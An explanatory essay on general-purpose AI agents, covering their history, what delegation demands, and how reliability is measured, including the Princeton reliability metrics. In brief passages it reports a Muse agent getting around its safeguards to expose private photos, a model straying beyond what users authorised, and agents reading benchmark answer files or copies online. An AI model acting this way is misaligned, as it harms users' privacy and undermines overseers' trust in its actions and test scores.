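# The General-Purpose Digital Agent: What It Would Be and How Reliable It Would Have to Be

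## What is a general-purpose digital agent?

A general-purpose digital agent is an AI system that a person could trust to finish any task people do on a computer. The term has no settled definition. It overlaps with "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that an employer could put straight into a remote job. The consumer products that most openly aim to be general-purpose agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both came out in September 2026.

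A hypothetical errand shows what the work involves. A woman's broadband provider has charged her $84 for a router she sent back in September. The return receipt is somewhere in her email, she logs household payments in a spreadsheet, and the provider accepts disputes only through a form on its website. She types one sentence to an agent, "Get the router charge sorted out." The work then goes roughly like this.

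1. Read. The agent searches her mailbox for the provider's name and finds the bill and a courier's receipt for the router.
2. Plan. It drafts a few steps: look in the spreadsheet to see whether she has already paid, sign in to the provider's site, file the dispute with the receipt attached.
3. Act. It opens the spreadsheet and looks up October.
4. Observe. October's payment is $84 above the usual amount. She has paid, so she needs a refund and not just a corrected bill, and the plan changes.
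5. Continue. The agent fills in the form, and the site rejects it because the field for the router's serial number is empty. The agent returns to the mailbox, finds the number on an old delivery note, and submits again. This time the site returns a reference number.
6. Report. It enters the reference number in the spreadsheet and writes to her: dispute filed, refund due within ten days, nothing for her to do until then.

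The agent is built around a large language model, which can only produce text. Software around the model passes it the request and a description of each tool it may use, such as "search the mailbox". To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details it needs, here the search terms. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply instead of another tool request, or until the software hits a limit on time or money. The model's only information about the mailbox is what the tools return, so if the first search misses the receipt, the agent may carry on as though no receipt existed.

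### The vocabulary

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as answering. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) conclude that the term has no standard definition, and they compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and its own use of tools. A fixed program that pays the rent every month meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because no model directs it. The loop definition is closer to Anthropic's.

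A tool is a function that the agent can call, and a tool call is the model output that triggers the tool. The harness is the software around the model that lets it read files, use tools and act. The same model can run in several harnesses. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the success rate is the share of runs that meet all of the task's requirements. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, which lets people compare agents.

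An agent can get the main answer right and still not meet "all of the task's requirements". *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday tasks, one of which asks the agent to pick a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. The agent has to deal with conflicting files. For example, a bistro is open according to a saved listing, but an email confirms that someone has hired the whole place for that evening. Across 531 runs, with many pairings of model and harness, 522 chose the right venue, but only 152 (28.6%) passed. In 331 of the failed runs, the only fault was that the agent had not named the files that supported its choice, which the request had asked for. If the grader had checked only the choice of restaurant, the success rate would have been 98%. Both figures are correct, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the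 grader required.

The same task shows why people who test agents record the harness as well as the model. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine runs in the Codex harness failed only on file names, compared with one of nine in the OpenClaw harness. Nine runs is a small sample, and Koc and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered far more than the harness across the whole benchmark.

### Chatbots, scripts and single-job agents

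A chatbot could also have helped with the router charge by drafting a good complaint, but the woman would then have had to find the receipt and serial number and fill in the form herself. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) draws the same contrast in its sales pitch, saying that Muse "doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work". The difference also changes the consequences of a mistake, because a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer but reads about an agent's wrong action only after it has happened.

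Scripts and macros also act on a computer with nobody at the keyboard, but a programmer chose their steps in advance. The missing serial number would have stopped a script unless its author had planned for that case. Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, made this distinction in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994). They contrasted the rigid order of steps in a script with their own program, which worked out its steps as it went and backed up when one failed. Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, sees less of a difference. In The New World's *The rise and flaws of agentic AI*, he calls agentic AI "just an extension of traditional automation" with some AI competence added. That description is fair for much of what companies sell as agents, since some of it follows a predefined workflow. It fits the router errand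 less well, because the useful part was a recovery that nobody had scripted.

Other agents are built for one job. Kautz, Selman and colleagues (1994), at AT&T Bell Laboratories, built a system that handled the arrangements for a visitor to their laboratory, and customer-service agents are the common example today. Builders of single-purpose agents can write rules for the situations that come up and test the agents on them repeatedly. The New World reports that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, who also founded a company that makes customer-service agents, urges other founders to narrow the domain until an intractable problem becomes solvable. But nobody can test a general-purpose agent in advance on every errand its users will think of, which is a large part of why its reliability is hard to establish.

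### Two ways to work a computer

An agent can use a computer through the screen, as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model outputs an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing certain words. The harness carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the process repeats. Many agents that work in a browser also read the code behind the page, which is easier to parse than a picture of it. The main advantage of working through the screen is that the agent can try to use any program a person can use. But it is slow, and the agent may click the wrong button.

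The other way is to send commands to software without going through the screen. Many services offer an application programming interface, or API, a set of commands that other programs can use to fetch or change data. A computer's command line similarly takes typed instructions instead of clicks on icons. Commands are fast and exact, but the agent can use only those that somebody has provided and that it has permission to use. In the router errand, the agent would probably use APIs for the mailbox and the spreadsheet, and a browser for the provider's form, because the provider offers nothing else.

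Benchmarks tend to test agents either on desktops and websites or through the command line, tool calls and APIs. OSWorld has 369 tasks on real desktops, and WebArena has 812 on working copies of shopping, forum, code and map sites, while ShellBench takes the second approach. A high score in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. The new products combine the two. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, each Dots agent has its own browser and plugins for more than 4,000 apps, and it signs in to websites with saved passwords that are never given to the model.

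### From softbots to Dots

Etzioni began his "softbot" (software robot) project in 1991. The worked example in the 1994 paper is sending the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The softbot could not read English, so the user filled in a form, which the program translated into a logical formula. It then ran a network command that listed every Mitchell at the university, and asked the user to choose if there were several. A planning program then searched for a sequence of commands that would deliver the memos, and tried another route when one failed. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) compared the softbot to a hotel concierge, who handles the whole job for the guest. They also admitted that it seldom ran for more than a few days without a reboot.

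That was already an agent loop that worked through commands. But the softbot lacked general knowledge. Its makers had to write a logical description of each internet service by hand, including details such as one address finder needing a person's city or institution before it could search. They could do this for a few dozen services, but not for a web of pages that people wrote for other people.

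Pattie Maes, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to get the knowledge from the user instead. Her agents watched what a person did and offered to take over anything repetitive. One could detect, for instance, that its user always forwarded messages containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. In her 1995 essay *Intelligent Software*, Maes argued that people would have to stop operating computers step by step and start delegating to them, a shift she anticipated by about thirty years.

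Training on much of the public internet gave large language models the missing knowledge, such as roughly how a refund form works. In December 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions by searching and following links in a text-only browser. In September 2022, the start-up Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that operated ordinary web applications by clicking and typing. The idea reached a wide public in November 2023, when *AI is about to completely change how we use computers* (Gates, 2023) described a near future in which people tell a device what they want instead of switching between apps. Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been writing about agents since a 1995 book.

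Products followed within a year. In October 2024 Anthropic let developers try a version of its model Claude that operated a desktop computer using screenshots, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser. In March 2025 a Chinese product called Manus drew enormous attention as a "general AI agent". But Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*, reported that users who tested Manus found its performance unreliable and its output questionable. The article also covers a survey by the research firm CB Insights of more than 40 business customers of AI agents. Nearly half named reliability as a problem, making it the most common one.

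In 2026 agents became a mass product. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people can run themselves, and launched it in the United States on September 8. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so it can keep working while the user is away. Within six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, by a Meta count that Koc and colleagues cite, and they used it most for shopping. OpenAI announced Dots on September 29. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the announcement, describes an always-on agent that runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer. On stage the executives called it "built to handle everything", but it had a few problems during the live demonstrations.

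### Able and trusted

Maes identified two problems in building an agent. *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on her 1994 paper, describes them as competence, which is how the agent comes to know when and how to help, and trust, which is how its makers can ensure that the user feels comfortable delegating. The definition of trust should be stricter, since people can feel comfortable with an agent that does not deserve it. "We never will get 100 percent accuracy", Maes said in a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet. She added that delegating to a person also means losing some accuracy.

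A more competent agent is not automatically more trustworthy. Etzioni and Weld worried that a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might do so by deleting irreplaceable files. It would have done exactly what its user asked, and a better planner would give it more ways to do so. Meta's staff tested Muse before its launch, and Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that one employee found it so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a honeymoon. But when another employee asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its safeguards and exposed private photos. OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at about the time it launched Dots. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, one of the model's shortcomings was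 in staying within the scope of its tasks and what users had authorized.

The same problem could arise in the router errand. Suppose the provider's website had offered a $60 credit in full settlement, and the agent had clicked "accept". The agent would report that the dispute was settled, but the woman would be $24 short on a deal she never agreed to. An agent that avoids this mistake nine times in ten can clearly settle a bill, but how much more reliable would it have to be before she could stop checking its work?

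## What would it have to be able to do?

The router errand takes one afternoon and three programs. A system that could take over any computer task would have to do much more, though descriptions of such a system differ on how much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*. It would join a company, be onboarded like a new employee, message colleagues, use the company's software, and spend weeks working alone on a large project. The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a higher standard in *Machines of Loving Grace* with "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that could also do anything a person can do when working virtually. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) had set a lower standard, with 466 test questions for general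 AI assistants, all simple for people to understand but often tedious to answer. The hardest are meant for a "near perfect general assistant", which can take arbitrarily long sequences of actions with any number of tools. In one of these, the assistant has to identify the smaller-looking of two astronauts in a NASA photograph, find the other members of that person's astronaut group, and work out which of them spent the least time in space and how long that was, to the minute.

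The descriptions differ most on breadth. Aschenbrenner's worker could do every job that people can do remotely. Amodei's system would have text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and could order materials or run laboratory equipment through a computer. GAIA is much narrower than the description of its top level suggests. It never requires the assistant to do more than click on a website, because the researchers had not settled how to test uploads, comments or bookings without spamming real sites. An assistant with a perfect score might still be unable to file the router dispute.

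On skill, Amodei wants the system to do every task better than the most capable humans could. Aschenbrenner asks whether it could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs. Mialon and colleagues ask only for the robustness of an average person. Their test questions took people 6 to 17 minutes, and people got 92% right, against 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. The best agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had reached about 65%. Delegation needs a level of skill between that of an average person and that of the best in the world. People hand their taxes to accountants who are not the best in the world, but they wouldn't hand them to an average member of the public.

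Aschenbrenner's worker goes away for weeks and comes back with the project finished. Amodei's would also work independently for hours, days or weeks, but "asking for clarification as necessary". An assistant answering GAIA's questions doesn't need to ask, because the researchers removed the ambiguity beforehand. To check for ambiguity, they had two more people answer each question, and nearly a third of the questions needed correcting or dropping. A request like "Get the router charge sorted out" is under-specified. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask under-specified questions, but they left those for future work.

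### The requirements, in one job

Suppose a furniture wholesaler with 30 employees wants an agent to collect payment on its overdue invoices. The agent would have to handle unfamiliar software, use private context, learn on the job, keep work going for weeks, deal with other people, know when to ask, and stay within its authority.

The agent would first have to be able to use the software, because it could do nothing else without it. The wholesaler keeps its accounts in a common package, but its larger customers make suppliers raise payment queries through the customers' own websites. Each site is different, so the agent would have to work out how to use each one the first time it visited. Mialon and colleagues let assistants use any tools because they thought closed test environments might measure how well an assistant had learned certain commands rather than how well it coped with the real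 world.

An agent that could work all the software would still need to learn about the customers, for example that one always pays in the first week of the month and another is withholding money over a damaged delivery. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who has not read the company's documents or talked to anyone on the team. He thought a model with room for very long texts might solve this "onboarding problem" by reading everything. But reading only helps with what somebody wrote down, and as the programmer ezyang (2026) points out, a model may have to talk to people to get the rest. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that the more background a task needs, the more private information it exposes.

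The agent would also have to learn on the job, since some of what it needs to know does not exist on its first day. If the owner tells it in March to write to a customer's bookkeeper and not to the director, she shouldn't have to repeat this in April. Other lessons come only from doing the work. ezyang gives the example of releasing a software feature, which people can experience only by releasing one, however long that takes. So even an agent that learned as well as a person might need some weeks in the job before the owner could rely on it.

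Working over days can mean thinking at length or returning to a task after long waits. Aschenbrenner had the first in mind. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, or 240,000 in a 40-hour week, while the models of 2024 could use only hundreds coherently. Chasing an invoice is an example of the second. It might take forty minutes of work spread over six weeks. The agent has to resume the task after ten days without a reply and notice that the customer has paid half in the meantime.

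It also has to get things from people, such as a date from a customer or proof of delivery from the warehouse, and this depends partly on their willingness to help. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describing how staff there connected ChatGPT to their workplace chat. People really disliked it when a coworker's ChatGPT asked them for help, even with work they would happily have done if the coworker had asked. An agent could write a good message to the warehouse and still wait longer for an answer than the owner would.

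Knowing when to ask is harder to define. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that current AI systems comply with almost any request their safety training and system instructions do not rule out. A better agent would notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and stop to check. Asking about everything would not help, because the owner would be back to making every decision.

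Finally, the agent's passwords will let it do more than the owner wants. It could enter a discount or write off a debt in the accounting package even if she had approved neither. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as transferring authority and responsibility, with clear boundaries, as well as dividing up work. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei lists limits on authority in his description, perhaps because both have a good employee in mind and assume one would respect those limits.

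Researchers' criteria for agents only partly match these requirements. Lassiter and Bent sort existing tests under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. These headings cover the requirements for software, learning and long tasks quite well. But autonomy in this scheme is the capacity to operate without external guidance, so an agent that stopped to consult the owner would seem to be less of an agent.

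Suppose an agent met every requirement except knowing when to ask. The wholesaler has sixty overdue invoices this month. A customer who owes $48,000 replies that the owner agreed to wait for payment until replacement chairs arrive. The agent searches the email and finds no record of this, because the owner made the promise by phone. Her rules allow a final notice after 45 days, so the agent sends one. The customer was telling the truth and finds another supplier, even though the agent used the customer's website correctly, remembered the history, wrote politely and stayed within its authority.

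The next month the owner reads all sixty letters before they go out. Fifty-nine may be fine, but she can't tell in advance which one the agent should have asked her about. Because the agent lacks this one ability, she loses most of the benefit of the other six.

### One agent or many services

None of this has to come from a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of task-focused systems that together could do everything a general agent could. He argued that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no one service needs the skills of all the others. Because people would keep needing help with new tasks, the collection would include a service for developing new services. Developers could test each component separately, reuse the ones that worked, and use independent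 systems to check one another. A single agent would need the same functions, but they would be harder to test because they would be hidden inside it.

Drexler was arguing against superintelligent agents that modify themselves, but much of his argument also applies to an agent that does an invoice clerk's work. The wholesaler could have one service that matches payments to invoices, another that drafts letters, and another that uses the customers' websites. The letter-writing service would have no access to the bank account, so it could not move money by mistake.

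This arrangement has trouble with the phone promise. Some component has to connect the customer's reply with the missing chairs and the final notice, and then ask the owner before the letter goes. Drexler's scheme includes a service that could do this, by coordinating the others behind "a seamless interface". But that coordinator would need the private context, the memory and the judgment about when to ask, and to the owner it would look just like a general-purpose agent. Drexler could fairly reply that the owner is still better off, because the coordinator can have narrow powers and each service beneath it has been tested separately.

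Drexler thought that packing general abilities into one agent made the engineering harder. Large language models have weakened that part of his case, because a single model now translates, summarises and writes code. Still, Dots uses separate plugins for other companies' apps, so products now mix the two designs.

A more cautious proposal is to stop AI from acting at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later worked on AI risk, argued that advanced AI should by default be a "tool". A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent also takes the action. Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. Say the owner used to spend 15 minutes researching and writing each letter, and now spends 3 minutes approving a draft. Even if the tool drafts instantly, she can be at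 most five times faster, because she still has to approve each letter. Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, since it can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act.

That last step holds for capability but not for reliability. An agent that can hold back a letter won't necessarily hold back the right one, and the 3 minutes the owner spends checking give her some protection. Gwern's answer is that this protection shrinks as people come to trust a system and check it less, and that their involvement may eventually do harm. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human partners at first contributed a great deal. From around 2007, the humans' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. But by then the programs were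 far better than their partners, and an agent that sends one disastrous letter in sixty is not yet that far ahead of its owner in handling invoices. Gwern allows for this, expecting people to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse".

Gwern's forecast of what companies would build has held up better than Karnofsky's. In a 2023 online discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but noted that developers were turning the models into agents as fast as possible because of the economic value. The launches of Muse and Dots also support Gwern's forecast. However, they are only evidence of what sells, and companies can sell an agent before anyone should leave it unsupervised.

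Some critics have a narrower complaint, about picturing the agent as a "worker". This picture is common in the industry. Miessler, in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, reports that Anthropic tells business customers to brief its Claude Tag agent "like a capable new hire", let it own the process, and verify the result. The critics worry that developers who set out to replace a person will build in more independence than the work needs. Companies design roles around people, so copying a role can miss the need behind it. The wholesaler needs customers to pay sooner, and a payment link on every invoice and an automatic reminder might achieve most of that without an agent.

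Aschenbrenner's best reply is that less complete systems would probably require companies to do a lot of tedious work changing their procedures, whereas a drop-in worker could use the arrangements that already exist for people. Each side seems right about a different kind of work. Changing procedures is worthwhile for reminders, which go out every week in the same form, but not for the customer with the phone promise or the many other odd jobs that come up only once. A general agent would be most useful for those odd jobs, but they are also the hardest to test it on.

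### What would count as a test

Anyone who claims to have built a general-purpose digital agent should be able to give three numbers: the share of computer tasks it covers, its success rate on them, and how much human attention it needs. Existing measures tend to omit at least one of these. Mialon and colleagues suggest judging a system that solves the GAIA benchmark as a "t-AGI", meaning one that beats most human experts on most tasks when the experts have time *t*. For GAIA, *t* would be measured in minutes. This definition gives a rough share of tasks and a level of difficulty, but it doesn't limit how much human attention the system can use.

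A better test would start with a random sample of what people do on computers, including work in programs that only one company uses. The agent would get each request in the user's own words. It could ask questions, but the time the user spent answering them would count as supervision. A run would fail if the agent exceeded its authority, even if the result was good.

The test would also have to repeat each task, because an average success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that succeeds in 90% of all runs might always complete nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth, and its users would soon learn which tasks to do themselves. Or it might succeed nine times in ten at every task, in which case they could never safely leave it unsupervised with anything important. The useful figure is therefore the share of tasks on which the agent reaches the required success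 rate.

It is less clear what that rate should be. Mialon and colleagues associate full automation with zero errors, because even a 1% error rate means a person must stay involved. That seems too strict, given that people answering the paper's questions were wrong 8% of the time, and employers let people work unsupervised every day. A test might instead require a 99% success rate on at least 95% of the sampled tasks, with nobody reviewing the results and the agent asking no more questions than a capable employee would. But the rate needed depends on the task, since 99% is more than most people need for picking restaurants and far too low for paying a company's wages.

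## What does it mean for an agent to be reliable?

Suppose two agents, one steady and one erratic, both succeed in 80% of their runs on the same 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run, so its users have to check every result.

Two measures distinguish these agents. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k runs succeed. For three runs, their values are as follows.

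| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 0.8³ = 51.2% |

Which figure matters depends on how the results are used. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the erratic agent three times, keep whichever version passes, and get working code 99.2% of the time. The woman with the router charge can't file three disputes and keep the best one. If the erratic agent has to send a customer the right statement three months in a row, it has a 51.2% chance of getting all three right.

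Testers can't see an agent's true chances, so they run each task n times and count the c runs that succeed. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The final figures are averages over all the tasks. For each task, the pass^k formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure, and the pass@k formula gives the share that contain at least one success. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, four of the ten possible groups of three are free of failures, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because every group of three includes at least one success. Cubing each task's observed success rate would be simpler, but the result is too high on average. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 58%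 by that method, compared with the correct 51.2% by the counting formula.

Real agents fall between the two cases because their tasks differ in difficulty. An agent can do some tasks every time and others never, and on the rest the outcome may depend on which search result it opens first. An agent that always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and solves the other 40 half the time also averages 80%. Its pass^3 is 65% and its pass@3 is 95%. If runs are independent, any agent with an 80% average has a pass^3 between 51.2% and 80%.

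### Four parts of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions catches only one kind of unreliability. An agent may also fail when a website changes or a user words a request differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a fuller definition in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Engineers there usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. The Princeton team argues that this definition can't yet be applied to agents, because people don't agree on what counts as a failure, nobody can list the requests an agent will get, and the software around it keeps changing. The team instead uses twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, to measure four properties that recur across the older fields.

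**Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so an agent can be perfectly consistent without ever succeeding. Two more metrics compare the agent's actions between runs, one by how often it takes each type of action and the other by the order in which it takes them. The last metric, for resources such as time and money, is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next would score poorly.

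**Robustness** is how well the agent copes when conditions change. The score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it separately for technical faults, changes in the format of data and tools, and rewording of the request.

**Predictability** is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to have failed. After each task, the testers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely its confidence matches its success rate. The testers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The testers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the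 success got the higher confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* counts ties as half, so an agent that gives random confidence ratings scores 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The furniture wholesaler's case shows why discrimination matters. Suppose her agent drafts sixty letters, reports 98% confidence in each, and gets fifty-nine right. Its calibration is almost perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, so she doesn't know which letter to check. An agent that reported far too little confidence in all sixty letters, but the least in the wrong one, would be more useful to her.

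**Safety** has a narrow meaning here, which is how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. For severity, the testers give the worst violation in each offending task a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtract the average weight from 1. The combined safety score is:

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and recommend treating it as a hard limit, because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well on 99 tasks and wipes a company's database on the hundredth has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, wiping the database would lower the agent's overall score by only 0.0025.

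Reporting safety separately only partly solves this, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a trivial breach in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. Anyone choosing between those two agents would have to look at compliance and severity separately.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 of the GAIA questions and customer-service tasks from τ-bench (tau-bench), in which the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. A run of an airline task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26.

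Each model did every task five times. The team turned off random word choice in the models where possible, so much of the remaining variation came from sources like rounding in the hardware. They also had GPT-4o write five casual versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations, and injected faults into 20% of the agent's tool calls. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, gives these ranges across the 15 agents.

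| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency: outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency: types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency: order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency: resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness: faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness: changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness: reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability: calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
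| Predictability: discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Predictability: Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety: compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety: severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But how small the overall gain looks depends partly on the scale. Between the agents at the bottom and top of the ranking, the failure rate fell by about 70%, from 83% to 25%, while the distance from perfect reliability fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. On this scale, reliability also improved, though less than capability did.

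In *New Paper*, an essay on their preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They therefore don't expect progress to follow a straight line through their data, which would reach 100% in three years.

An error in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes out of five earned 0 instead of 0.36. The essay's range of 30% to 75% comes from that version and is too low. The corrected score still slightly overstates consistency, because five runs can agree by luck. The erratic agent from the start of this section would average about 0.49 over five runs, and the steady agent would get 1. The three real agents with success rates of 79% to 80% scored between 0.81 and 0.87. On these figures, the best agents are closer to the steady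 agent than to the erratic one, although Rabanser and colleagues call consistency low across the board.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. The agents were also more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them.

On robustness, eight of the 15 agents scored a perfect 1.00 for handling faults. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope so well with broken tools yet stumble over reworded requests. Their published pseudocode suggests a simpler explanation. After injecting a fault, the test software itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it shows the agent an error. Only about 2% of calls would therefore end in an error that the agent had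 to handle. The effect of rewording is harder to explain away. The top-ranked agent scored 0.84 on it, which means that a 75% success rate would drop to about 63% if requests were worded the way people actually type. The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where there are fewer ways for a misreading to cause a mistake.

Calibration has improved a lot in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved only somewhat on τ-bench, where most agents' confidence was still almost no guide to which tasks they had got right. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

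This weakness is hard to see in the combined Brier score. An agent that was right 80% of the time and reported 80% confidence after every task would score 0.84, the same as the best real agent. The three agents with success rates of 79% to 80% scored 0.80 or 0.81, so their users would have been slightly better off ignoring the stated confidence and relying on the agent's average success rate.

Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a financial error, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount. The paper slightly understates the severity of the violations when it describes most of them as low to moderate. On the dashboard, ten of the 15 agents have a severity score of 0.50 or less, which means their average violation was of medium severity or worse.

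These numbers come from two benchmarks, and the team used only one harness for each. Twenty-six airline tasks and a set of factual questions cover little of what people do on computers, and another harness might produce different results, as ShellBench's restaurant task suggests. The team's own audit shows how much a harness can affect results. Before the final version, the GAIA harness failed on every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet because one software component was missing. It also let agents open a file that contained the answers, and some agents found copies of the answers online. The Princeton team fixed the faults and blocked access to the answers.

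The study turned off randomness, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use, and its safety scores depend on the judgment of another language model, GPT-4o. The newest models it tested also predate GPT-6 Astra, which runs Dots.

### Is reliability just capability?

Reliability matters separately from success rate as long as agents make mistakes. Two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. If one always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find the fault or keep the agent away from those tasks. A perfect agent would make the distinction unnecessary, since it would always be consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the agents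 improve.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. An agent with a 99% success rate can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, however its failures are spread, so a separate measure adds little. But a high success rate on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that the agent will cope with reworded requests, and it puts no limit on the damage from the remaining failures. Failures also add up with repetition, since an agent with a 99% chance of success on each of 100 jobs has only a 37% chance of succeeding at all of them. In their essay, the Princeton researchers estimate that for high-stakes work without supervision, success rates would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering.

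Another objection is that consistency isn't always good. Someone who asks twice for birthday party ideas wants different ideas the second time. An agent that varies its methods may also get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can change the weights of the measures or leave out any that don't suit their purpose.

A measure of reliability for delegated work should probably leave out quite a lot. The woman with the router charge wants the same outcome every time and has no reason to care whether the agent opened the spreadsheet before the mailbox. An auditor might care, and a company with a fixed budget will want steady costs. Yet outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, while the consistency of actions and resources makes up two-ninths. A buyer who looked only at the overall score could reject an agent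 for finding different ways to reach the same outcome.

### Simple questions, every time

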